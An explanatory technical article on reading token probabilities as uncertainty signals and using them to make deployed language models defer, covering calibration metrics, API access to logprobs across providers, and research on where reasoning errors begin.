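# Token probabilities as uncertainty signals, and their use to trigger deferral in deployed language models

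## What a token probability is, and what deferral asks of it

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. Developers can often read these probabilities. If no token was clearly more probable than the others, a deployed system can treat that as a warning and defer, which means withholding the answer, adding a caution to it or sending the case to a person.

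Deferral is useful because a model's wording is a poor guide to its reliability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong, though each would look like a plain fact on its own. Kalai and colleagues partly blame benchmarks, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing. The differing answers also suggest that the model's probability was spread over several dates, and a system that read the probabilities could have caught this before showing anyone a date.

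### From scores to probabilities

At each position, meaning each step of the generated text, the network outputs a list of scores called logits, one real number for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i. The results are all positive and add up to one.

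*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the text "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, and dividing each by the total, 7.49, gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same amount to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. A token's probability is therefore relative to the other candidates, and it can be high simply because the alternatives are poor.

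A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token probability. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and smaller probabilities have more negative logprobs. For example, 0.5 becomes about −0.69 and 0.01 becomes about −4.6. Engineers prefer logprobs because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which soon becomes too small to work with, while its logprob is the sum of its token logprobs.

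Choosing a token from the distribution is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so in the example it writes "all" every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why most systems instead sample a token at random in proportion to its probability. In the example, sampling produces "that" about once in twelve draws. Before applying softmax, the software divides every logit by a setting called temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between candidates, and a high one narrows them.

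| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Sampling and temperature both matter to anyone building a trigger. A sampled token may have a low probability because of an unlucky draw, even though the model clearly favoured another token at that position. Temperature can also change the reported number. For the same model at the same position, the probability of "all" is 0.44 before the software applies a temperature of 0.1 and 0.95 after. According to a forum answer under the title *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*, vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, takes logprobs from the raw output, before temperature. Other software and other settings may differ, and a threshold fitted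 to one kind of number will trigger deferral at the wrong times if applied to the other.

What a token probability means also depends on how the model was trained. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, so its probabilities approximate how often each continuation would follow in such text. A tuned model is further trained on instructions paired with good responses, and usually on human preferences between responses. This training shifts its probabilities toward answers people like and often makes them a less reliable measure of accuracy.

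### Refusal, hedging and escalation

Deferral takes one of several forms. Refusal means declining to answer because confidence is low. Hedging means answering while saying that the answer, or some part of it, is uncertain. Escalation means passing the case to a person or a stronger model.

In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) put refusal and hedging on one scale. Their refusal function runs from 0, where the system returns its answer, to 1, where it declines. Values in between cover partial abstention, such as saying that it cannot answer and then offering a guess. They name three grounds for abstaining: the question has no available answer, the model lacks confidence in its response, or the request or response conflicts with human values. Token probabilities bear directly only on the model's confidence. A model that declines to help with a weapon may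 have no doubt about the chemistry, so a probability trigger is the wrong tool for refusing such requests.

Each token probability applies to a single position, but the decision to defer usually concerns a whole answer. The system therefore has to combine the probabilities into a confidence score, one number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. It may start from the top token's probability at each position, or from measures such as the ratio of the top two candidates' probabilities or the entropy. The system defers when the score is below a threshold.

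### The assumptions behind the trigger

Every such trigger relies on three inferences: that a low probability means the model is unsure, that an unsure model's answer is more likely to be wrong, and that someone else should handle the case when the answer is likely to be wrong. Each is a reasonable rule of thumb, but each can fail.

A low token probability does not necessarily mean that the model is unsure of its answer. Uncertainty in language generation has no agreed formal definition, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) points out, but in ordinary use an unsure model is one that might well give a different answer if asked again. A different wording is not a different answer. If "computer" and "PC" both fit a sentence and each gets a probability of 0.45, a trigger that looks only at the top token registers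 about even odds, though a reader would see no doubt about the meaning. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and showed that it can reverse a comparison between answers. Asked to choose the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they rewrote the right option as "U.S. of A.", the model favoured "Canada", a worse answer in a more common form of words.

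*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that a high token probability need not mean an equally high chance of being right. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a model is rewarded for predicting tosses correctly. Its best policy is to say "heads" every time, so the probability of that token should climb toward 1 while the chance of being right stays at 60%. The paper concludes that token probabilities should not serve as estimates of events in the world, and that models should state such estimates in their output instead. This is a strong objection to reading 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right, but a weaker one to using token probabilities to rank answers. If every best guess had a probability of 1, there would be nothing left to rank, but reward training normally includes a penalty for straying far from the pretrained model, which keeps the probabilities short of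 that limit. How much useful variation remains has to be measured.

A model's uncertainty helps predict errors only if its unsure answers are wrong more often than its sure ones. There is good reason to expect this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which have no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training text. With little evidence for any one date, the model spreads probability over many dates, nearly all of them wrong. Uncertainty may not reveal popular misconceptions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a set of test questions on which models reproduce familiar human misconceptions, as a case where a wrong answer need not come from random guessing. A model whose training text repeated many times that the Great Wall of China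 is visible from the Moon may say so with high probability.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) document this failure in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They drew several answers to each trivia question from Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. For a substantial share of the questions, all the answers had the same meaning, but on some of these questions the shared answer was wrong. They call these answers "confidently wrong".

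Agnimo and colleagues tested the comparison more broadly, with 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks. On short factual questions, most scores separated right answers from wrong ones at least moderately well, and those built on token probabilities were among the strongest. On longer responses that had to stay faithful to a supplied document, many did little better than chance. For one model on that task, the number of tokens in the response identified faulty responses better than any uncertainty score. The three models were small and older, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. Performance varied enough between tasks to justify testing any deferral trigger on the task it will be used for.

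Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard case for handing over when an error is likely: when a network that diagnoses disease has low confidence, control should pass to human doctors. This assumes that the doctor will do better and that the improvement is worth the doctor's time. The questions that Wen and colleagues say a system should decline include some that no human or model could answer. Escalating these wastes effort, so the system should refuse them instead. For example, a customer who asks for next week's winning lottery numbers should not be put through to a clerk.

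### Judging a confidence score: ten answers

Whether a score is useful in this chain depends on two properties, which are measured separately. Suppose two systems score the same ten answers, seven of which are right. System A gives all ten a confidence of 70%. System B gives the seven right answers 99% and the three wrong ones 95%.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the example of Guo and colleagues, out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence p:

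P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m and n is the number of answers. System A has a single occupied bin, with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so its ECE is 0. System B has an average confidence of 97.8% against the same accuracy. With ten bins, all its answers fall between 90% and 100%, and the ECE is 0.278. With twenty bins, the 95% answers separate from the 99% answers and the ECE becomes 0.292, although nothing about the system has changed. Definitions vary too: Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, describe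 a version that squares the gaps. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores, not their values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 such pairs. System A gives both answers the same score in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. System B scores the right answer higher in every pair, so its AUROC is 1.

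The Brier score measures the two abilities together. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. System A's right answers contribute 0.09 each and its wrong ones 0.49, for an average of 0.21. System B's right answers contribute almost nothing, but its wrong ones contribute about 0.90 each, for an average of 0.27.

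At a given threshold, coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. With a threshold of 97%, system B answers seven questions, all correctly, and defers the other three. For system A, any threshold either lets all ten answers through or defers them all.

| | System A: all at 70% | System B: right at 99%, wrong at 95% |
|---|---|---|
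| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.278 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage with no errors | none | 70% |

System A scores better than the other system on both ECE and the Brier score, but it is useless for deferral. Tian and colleagues make the same point about ECE with the example of a system that is perfectly calibrated because it guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is separate from calibration, and a threshold fitted on labelled data depends mainly on the former. Phillips and colleagues use held-out labelled questions to choose the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate among answered questions within a target. Their procedure doesn't require answers given a probability of 97% to be correct 97% of the time.

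Scores do need to match the true odds when there are no labels for fitting a threshold, or when a person will see the number and act on it. A developer who treated system B's scores as true odds and set the threshold at 90%, expecting at most one error in ten, would let through all ten answers, including three wrong ones.

A system with a respectable AUROC can also have a high error rate at the strict thresholds a cautious deployment needs. Suppose one of system B's wrong answers had scored 99% instead of 95%. The AUROC would still be 0.83, but a threshold of 97% would now let through eight answers, including one error, for a selective risk of 12.5%. No higher threshold could remove that error without also removing every right answer. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. When Ministral 8B, another small model, answered biomedical questions, thresholds on entropy-based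 scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% while still leaving a useful share of the questions answered. Adding a second signal, from a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict correctness, lowered the minimum error rate.

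## Obtaining token probabilities from a deployed model

A developer who uses a model through an API, an interface through which other software sends requests, can build a trigger only if the provider returns token probabilities with the text. Access to these probabilities has narrowed. As of late 2026, OpenAI supplies log probabilities for its GPT-6 models only when reasoning is off, and Google appears to have stopped supplying them for Gemini 3. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, can still read the full probability distribution over next tokens.

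### Who can get the numbers

Many current models are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Developers control how much working they do with a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings from any request unless the effort is "none". Developers can therefore get logprobs from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only by turning reasoning off, and cannot get them from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which do not accept "none".

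The restriction is older than GPT-6. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates it to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Another user in the thread used logprobs to judge answers drawn from retrieved documents, and lost them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Going back to an older model would not help for long, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027.

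Requests for logprobs can fail even with reasoning off. In March 2026, users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models this way. GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidates per position. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a logprob for the chosen token but gave a server error when the request asked for two or more candidates. Another user later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI may have since fixed these faults, which prevent a deferral trigger from comparing the top two candidates.

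Google's policy has changed more often. Dong (2025) announced logprobs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example. A request could return 1 to 20 candidates per position, and Dong suggested sending a case to a person when the top two were close. In late 2025, a developer complained in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that access had been intermittent for almost a year. By April 2026, users were reporting in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had worked until that day, now failed with a message that the model did not support logprobs.

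That summer J_Kvt asked Google whether this was a bug, in the forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that it was "WAI" (working as intended) and that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but this one is consistent with the error message.

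It is less clear whether Gemini 4 supports logprobs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe the Gemini 4 models released in October and November at length but do not mention logprobs in those entries. Google's general API reference still defines the logprob settings, but that does not show that any particular model supports them. A developer should assume that Gemini 4 does not until a test request returns logprobs. Anthropic's API had no setting for requesting logprobs from Claude models as of 2025, and a developer should check the current reference before planning to use them.

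Open-weight models avoid the problem because whoever runs the model can read the logits at every position, including during the reasoning. vLLM's *Gemma 4 Usage Guide* explains how to run Gemma 4, Google's open-weight family, whose smallest version needs only one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. Serving software may not return all the logits by default. TGI, Hugging Face's model server, returns the chosen token's logprob and, on request, those of the top few candidates, but no raw logits, according to the thread *Add scores output from TGI*. An operator who needs them can run the model directly in code. However, Gemma's probabilities describe Gemma's uncertainty, so they cannot replace those of a commercial model that answers the same question.

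### Hidden reasoning

Logprobs for the final answer would only partly solve the problem for reasoning models. OpenAI offers logprobs only for the assistant's messages and returns the reasoning only in encrypted form. The available probabilities therefore cover only tokens generated after the model has finished reasoning and, in most cases, settled on an answer.

Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened. In 60% of runs its reasoning arrives at 1912, and in the other 40% at 1915. Whichever year it reaches, it then writes that year with a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of an answer a is an average over all the lines of reasoning r that the model might have followed:

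P(a) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(a | r)

If the remaining 0.01 goes to the other year, the overall probability of 1912 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. The API would return P(a | r) for the reasoning sampled in that run, and this is always 0.99. A trigger with a threshold of 0.9 would never fire, although the model gives a different year in four runs out of ten. A developer who can't see the reasoning can detect this disagreement only by other means, such as asking the question several times.

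With reasoning turned off, the token probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty again, but they apply to a different answer, one that the model gave without working through the question. They may still help to separate easy questions from hard ones. The developer would have to test whether they predict errors in the reasoned answer.

Some systems may also mix answers produced with and without reasoning, and the developer may not notice. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says that Gemini may answer some requests without thinking first, even when thinking is on. If such a model also returns logprobs, a score of 0.95 could correspond to different error rates with and without reasoning. The developer should therefore record which answers followed reasoning and compare the two groups' error rates before applying a single threshold to both.

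### What a list of 20 candidates leaves out

A vocabulary may contain 200,000 tokens, so an API that lists the top 20 omits nearly all of them. To find the combined probability of the omitted tokens, one can convert the listed logprobs to probabilities and subtract their sum from one. Since the list contains the most likely tokens, no omitted token can be more probable than the least probable one listed.

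In Dong's example of the calculation, Gemini had to classify the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The logprobs were −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", which correspond to probabilities of 0.9788, 0.0081 and 0.0036. These add up to 0.9905, which leaves 0.0095 for the tokens not returned. None of those tokens can exceed 0.0036, so there must be at least three.

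This gap barely affects the top token's probability or its lead over the runner-up. It matters more for entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so a truncated list gives only part of it. The listed part is known, and the missing part has limits. Entropy is lowest if the missing probability sits on as few tokens as possible, each as probable as the last listed token until the remainder runs out. It is highest if the missing probability is spread evenly over every unlisted token. With a missing probability of m, a vocabulary of V tokens and k tokens listed, the most that the missing part can add is:

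m × ln((V − k) / m)

The table applies these limits to Dong's example and to an invented position where the probability is spread much more widely. In the invented position, the top token has a probability of 0.13 and the next nineteen have 0.03 each, which leaves 0.30 for the unlisted tokens. Both rows assume a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

| | Missing probability | Entropy from listed tokens only | Lowest possible entropy | Highest possible entropy |
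|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong's example | 0.0095 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Unsure position | 0.30 | 2.26 | 3.32 | 6.29 |

In both rows, the listed tokens alone give an entropy estimate below the lowest possible true value. Rescaling the listed probabilities to sum to one does not fix this. For the unsure position, it gives 2.88, still below the minimum of 3.32. The error is also largest where the model is least sure, which is where an accurate estimate matters most for triggering deferral.

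A truncated list is often enough for a trigger, which only needs to compare the entropy with a threshold. With a threshold of 1, Dong's example falls below and the unsure position above, however the missing probability is distributed. With a threshold of 4, the unsure position could fall on either side. A developer can avoid most of this problem by fitting the threshold to entropies computed from lists of the same length, but must refit it if the provider changes that length.

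Google notes in its API reference that the chosen candidates "may or may not be in" the list of top candidates, since sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token. Code that looks for the chosen token in the list will fail or read the wrong number when the token is missing. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that OpenAI masks the probability of tokens drawn from below the top 20, and developers have reported logprobs of −9999, which look like placeholders. One such value in a 20-token answer would lower the average logprob to about −500, even if every other token had a probability near 1.

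### Decoding settings and structured output

Many systems drop unlikely tokens before sampling, which, like temperature, can alter the reported probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. In the earlier example with "all" at 0.44 and "the" at 0.33, keeping only the top two tokens raises "all" to 0.57. If the API reports probabilities after this rescaling, they overstate the model's confidence.

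Providers increasingly control temperature and top-p themselves. OpenAI tells developers to remove both from GPT-6 requests that use reasoning, and according to Google Cloud, Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any custom values. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that OpenAI's API used to reject every top-p value except 0.98. Rescaling after a top-p of 0.98 would raise a probability by about 2% at most, so a hidden top-p at that value would do little harm, though a hidden temperature could do much more.

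Other ways of choosing tokens can distort the ranking of answers as well as the probability values. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (*Decoding Uncertainty*, 2025) tested several on small open-weight models. They measured how much an uncertainty score helped in discarding the most doubtful outputs first. On their scale, 100 matches a perfect ranking, and a negative value means that using the score tends to remove the better outputs. For German-to-English translation with a version of Llama 3 8B, a score based on the probability of the whole output reached 82 under greedy decoding. It reached 48 under beam search, which tracks several partial outputs and keeps the most probable, and −57 under contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that a weaker model finds less likely.

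These methods change the text as well as the probabilities, so distorted probabilities do not fully explain the drop. A method that discourages repetition did slightly better on average than greedy decoding on each of the three models tested. A deployed system therefore needs its threshold refitted after any change to the decoding method.

Structured output, which forces the model to follow a fixed format, can also cause logprobs to go missing. In January 2026 a developer reported in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 returned nine logprobs for a plain reply to "Hello!" but an empty list when the request required a set format. GPT-4.1 returned logprobs in both cases. An empty list sums to 0, the log of probability 1, so code that doesn't check for empty lists would treat the output as completely certain.

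A required format can also inflate the returned probabilities. Suppose a model asked to classify a review would give "Mixed" a probability of 0.70, "Neutral" 0.20, "Positive" 0.07 and "Negative" 0.03, but the format does not allow "Mixed". If the software removes it and rescales the rest, "Neutral" rises from 0.20 to 0.67, and the output no longer shows that the model gave the highest probability to a label that wasn't allowed. Brackets and field names also distort the signal, because the format leaves little or no choice about them and their probabilities are close to 1. A deferral trigger should therefore use only the probabilities of the tokens that hold the answer.

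### Checks before building on the signal

A developer can find most of these faults by sending a few dozen test requests with the same model, endpoint, reasoning effort and output format that the finished system will use.

- Confirm that the response has one logprob for every token of the answer, and make the system defer when any are missing.
- Add up the listed probabilities at each position. A total above one points to an error, such as counting the chosen token twice, and a total well below one makes entropy unreliable.
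- Search for placeholder values such as −9999, and for chosen tokens that are absent from the candidate list.
- If the API accepts a temperature, send the same prompt at 1 and at 0.5 and compare the first position. If the gap between the top two logprobs doubles, the API reports values from after temperature. If the gap stays the same, it reports them from before.
- Send one request 20 times and see how far the first position's probabilities move. A threshold finer than that variation will give different decisions on identical cases.
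- Look up the model's shutdown date, and repeat the checks on a schedule, since users found that Google's API stopped returning logprobs from one day to the next.

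## Measuring uncertainty at one position

A system must reduce the probabilities at a position to a single number before it can compare that number with a threshold. Developers use several measures for this, and the choice of measure can change which of two positions counts as less certain.

### Five measures

In the table, p₁ is the probability of the most likely token, p₂ that of the second most likely, and so on. V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

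| Measure | Formula | Range | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | −ln p(chosen token) | 0 upward | The chosen token was improbable |
| Top-two ratio | p₁ / p₂ | 1 upward | The top token is many times as likely as the runner-up |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0 to 1 | The top token leads by a lot of probability |
| Entropy | −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0 to ln V | Many tokens share the probability |
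| Top-k confidence | −(1/k) Σⱼ ln pⱼ, over the k likeliest tokens | ln k upward | Most of the k likeliest tokens have tiny probabilities |

Surprisal is the chosen token's logprob with the minus sign removed. It is the only one of the five measures that depends on which token the software picked. If sampling draws a token with a probability of 0.02 when another had 0.95, the surprisal is 3.9, while the other four measures show little uncertainty. Surprisal is therefore useful for catching unlucky draws, but not for judging whether one token was much more probable than the rest.

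The ratio and the margin both compare the top two tokens, but when both probabilities are small, the margin is always small and the ratio may not be. Probabilities of 0.66 and 0.33 give the same ratio as 0.04 and 0.02, while the margins are 0.33 and 0.02. The logarithm of the ratio equals the difference between the two logprobs, which is also the difference between the two logits.

Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, so an entropy of 0.69 corresponds to an even choice between two tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 12.2. These values are in nats, the unit that comes from natural logarithms. Some papers use base 2 and report entropy in bits, which makes the numbers 1.44 times as large. A threshold copied from such a paper without conversion would trigger deferral too rarely.

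Top-k confidence comes from work on reasoning models, where Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Deep Think with Confidence* to stop or discard unpromising lines of reasoning. It is the average negative logprob of the k most likely tokens, and a high value indicates certainty. When nearly all the probability sits on the top token, the other candidates have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms, which raise the average once negated (*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, 2026).

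The measure can give a very flat distribution a high confidence score. With k = 20, it reaches its minimum of 3.0 when twenty tokens share the probability equally. If all 200,000 tokens shared it equally, the value would be 12.2, even though no token would be more likely than any other. Real distributions are rarely that flat, but more spread does not always lower the score.

### Two positions on which the measures disagree

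Position A has three candidates, with probabilities of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06. Position B has one candidate at 0.48 and twenty-six at 0.02 each.

| | Position A | Position B | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the top token | 0.73 | 0.73 | Tie |
| Top-two ratio | 1.04 | 24 | A |
| Margin | 0.02 | 0.46 | A |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.88 | 2.39 | B |
| Top-3 confidence | 1.44 | 2.85 | A |
| Top-20 confidence | 11.96 | 3.75 | B |

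The last row requires seventeen more candidates at position A, each with an assumed probability of one in a million. Top-k confidence reverses its ranking of the positions because a larger k includes these very unlikely tokens. In this example the reversal happens at k = 4, so a score reported without its k is missing essential information.

The ratio and the margin show how close the top two tokens are. If the model must choose between "approve" and "reject", a ratio of 1.04 means that a slight change in the prompt could reverse the decision. Entropy is better for measuring how many alternatives remain. A has the same entropy as a choice among about 2.4 equally likely tokens, and B the same as a choice among about 11.

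Deferral usually depends on the chance that the answer is wrong, so the top token's probability, p₁, matters most here. If the probabilities were accurate and only one candidate could be right, the top token would be wrong 52% of the time at both positions. A trigger that deferred only when the ratio fell below 2 would still not defer at position B. A ratio threshold therefore also needs a minimum for p₁.

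Changing the temperature can reverse which distribution has the higher entropy. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. B's top token rises from 0.48 to 0.96, and its entropy falls to 0.32. A's entropy falls only to 0.73, so A now looks less certain by entropy as well as by the ratio of its top two probabilities. That ratio becomes 1.09 for A and 576 for B, and B's would be higher at any temperature. The ratio is therefore a safer choice when a developer can't tell whether an API reports probabilities from before or after temperature is applied, though the right threshold still depends on which it reports.

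### The logit ratio

A proposal from 2026 compares the top two logits instead of the probabilities. Its purpose is to improve speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. In the simplest version, the large model accepts drafted tokens until one differs from its own top choice, and discards the rest. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, relax the check. If the drafted token is the large model's second choice, their rule accepts it when the following ratio exceeds 0.9:

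r = z₂ / z₁

where z₁ and z₂ are the largest and second-largest logits. In their illustration, the rule accepts "lovely" in place of "nice", with a ratio of 0.911, but rejects "work" in place of "walk", with a ratio of 0.728.

Song and colleagues argue that softmax exaggerates differences when logits are large, and that r avoids this because multiplying every logit by the same factor leaves it unchanged. That is correct, but adding the same amount to every logit changes r without changing any probability. In the earlier four-word example, the logits of "all" and "the" were 1.2 and 0.9, which gives a ratio of 0.75 and a rejection. Adding 10 to all four logits raises the ratio to 0.97, so the word is accepted, although the probabilities are still 0.44 and 0.33. Subtracting 1 instead would make the ratio −0.5.

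A training objective that depends only on probabilities does not determine the constant added to all the logits. The ratio r therefore partly reflects this constant, which is unrelated to uncertainty. Song and colleagues observed that the top logits of their models were consistently positive, which keeps r between 0 and 1, but r still depends on the constant.

The rule can also treat very unequal candidates as a tie. With a top logit of 10, it accepts a runner-up whose logit is at most 1 lower, which makes it up to about 2.7 times less probable. With a top logit of 30, the permitted gap is 3, and the runner-up can be about 20 times less probable. Song and colleagues' plot for Qwen3-8B shows that tokens accepted by the rule span the full range of probability ratios. They regard this as a strength, since the rule recovers usable tokens that softmax suppresses.

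The rule works well for saving time. Averaged over five tasks, it raised the speed of Llama 3.1 70B from 4.40 to 4.76 times that of ordinary decoding. On Chinese-to-English translation, Qwen3-8B scored 29.67 with the rule and 29.71 without it on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. These results show that the substitutions do little harm on average, but not that r identifies doubtful answers.

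The ratio also fails with the logprobs that an API returns. Logprobs are never positive, and the second is always at least as far from zero as the first, so the ratio is never below 1 and every position would exceed the threshold of 0.9. The difference between the two logprobs is a better test of whether the top two tokens are nearly tied, because adding a constant to the logits doesn't affect it.

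### What uncertain positions contain

Many low-probability tokens could be replaced by another word without changing the reasoning. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew 16 responses to each problem from nine open-weight models on six sets of questions. Among the most frequent low-probability tokens, they found one group of interchangeable words, such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", and another of words that express doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood". Fu and colleagues likewise describe sharp drops in confidence with repeated tokens such as "wait" and "however".

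Low-probability tokens still carry information about errors. Pathak and colleagues compared right and wrong responses by the average probability of their least likely tokens. The lowest 10% of tokens separated the two groups best, with a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. However, this figure averages the size of the gap and ignores its direction. When Qwen2.5-Math answered arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP dataset, its wrong responses had higher confidence than its right ones. A reversed gap like this raises the average as much as one in the expected direction, so a developer has to check the direction for each model and task.

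Uncertainty also varies with the kind of token. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 660,480 responses from five open-weight reasoning models of the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families. The 258 questions came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They sorted the tokens by the characters in each, and looked separately at words that span several tokens.

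| Tokens | Mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Words and parts of words | 0.54 |
| Punctuation and formatting | 0.24 |
| Mathematical symbols | 0.16 |
| Digits | 0.05 |
| First token of a two-token word | 0.45 |
| Second token of a two-token word | 0.05 |

The first token of a word largely determines which word it will be, and the remaining tokens complete the spelling. Suppose a model answers a question with a city's name, and its tokenizer splits "Copenhagen" into "Cop" and "enhagen". If Stockholm was almost as likely, only the probability of "Cop" reflects that, because "enhagen" is nearly certain to follow "Cop" whether or not Copenhagen is right. A trigger that checks a name should therefore use the probability of its first token.

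Digits had the lowest entropy, probably because much of a calculation repeats numbers from the question or earlier steps. A fixed entropy threshold will therefore flag prose far more often than arithmetic. Being flagged less often doesn't make the arithmetic safer, since one wrong digit can spoil an answer while a different adjective rarely does. A developer can fit separate thresholds for words and digits, or limit the trigger to the tokens that state the answer.

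### Where errors begin

Some uncertain positions do mark the start of an error. In *AdaDec*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B write programs for 164 standard exercises. In the programs that failed their tests, they looked for the first token where the code's structure departed from a correct solution. Typically, the model wrote something like "return" where the program needed a "for" loop. The right token was usually the model's second or third choice.

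He and colleagues identified 46 such points and compared them with 2,889 other positions in the same programs. The median entropy was 1.26 at the errors and 0.03 at the other positions. About 87% of the errors came at the start of a line, where the token determines the next operation.

A large difference in medians is not enough for a reliable alarm, because ordinary positions outnumber errors by 63 to 1. Suppose 5% of the ordinary positions had an entropy above 1.26. A trigger with that threshold would catch half the errors, or 23, and raise about 144 false alarms. Only one alarm in seven would mark an error, and including the programs that passed their tests would lower that share further. The threshold would also need refitting for each model. He and colleagues found that about 13% of positions had an entropy above 1.2 for the smallest Qwen3 model, compared with fewer than 10% for the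 other eight models.

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. They split the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, into steps at each blank line. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each step was valid, and people checked its judgements. They defined a failure onset as any invalid step that followed a valid one.

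More than 85% of the errors began within the first 30% of the reasoning. Average entropy rose sharply where an error began, and invalid steps had higher entropy than valid ones overall. After the error, the model usually continued with steps consistent with it, and 43.5% of the failed attempts contained just one invalid step. Low entropy near the end of the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

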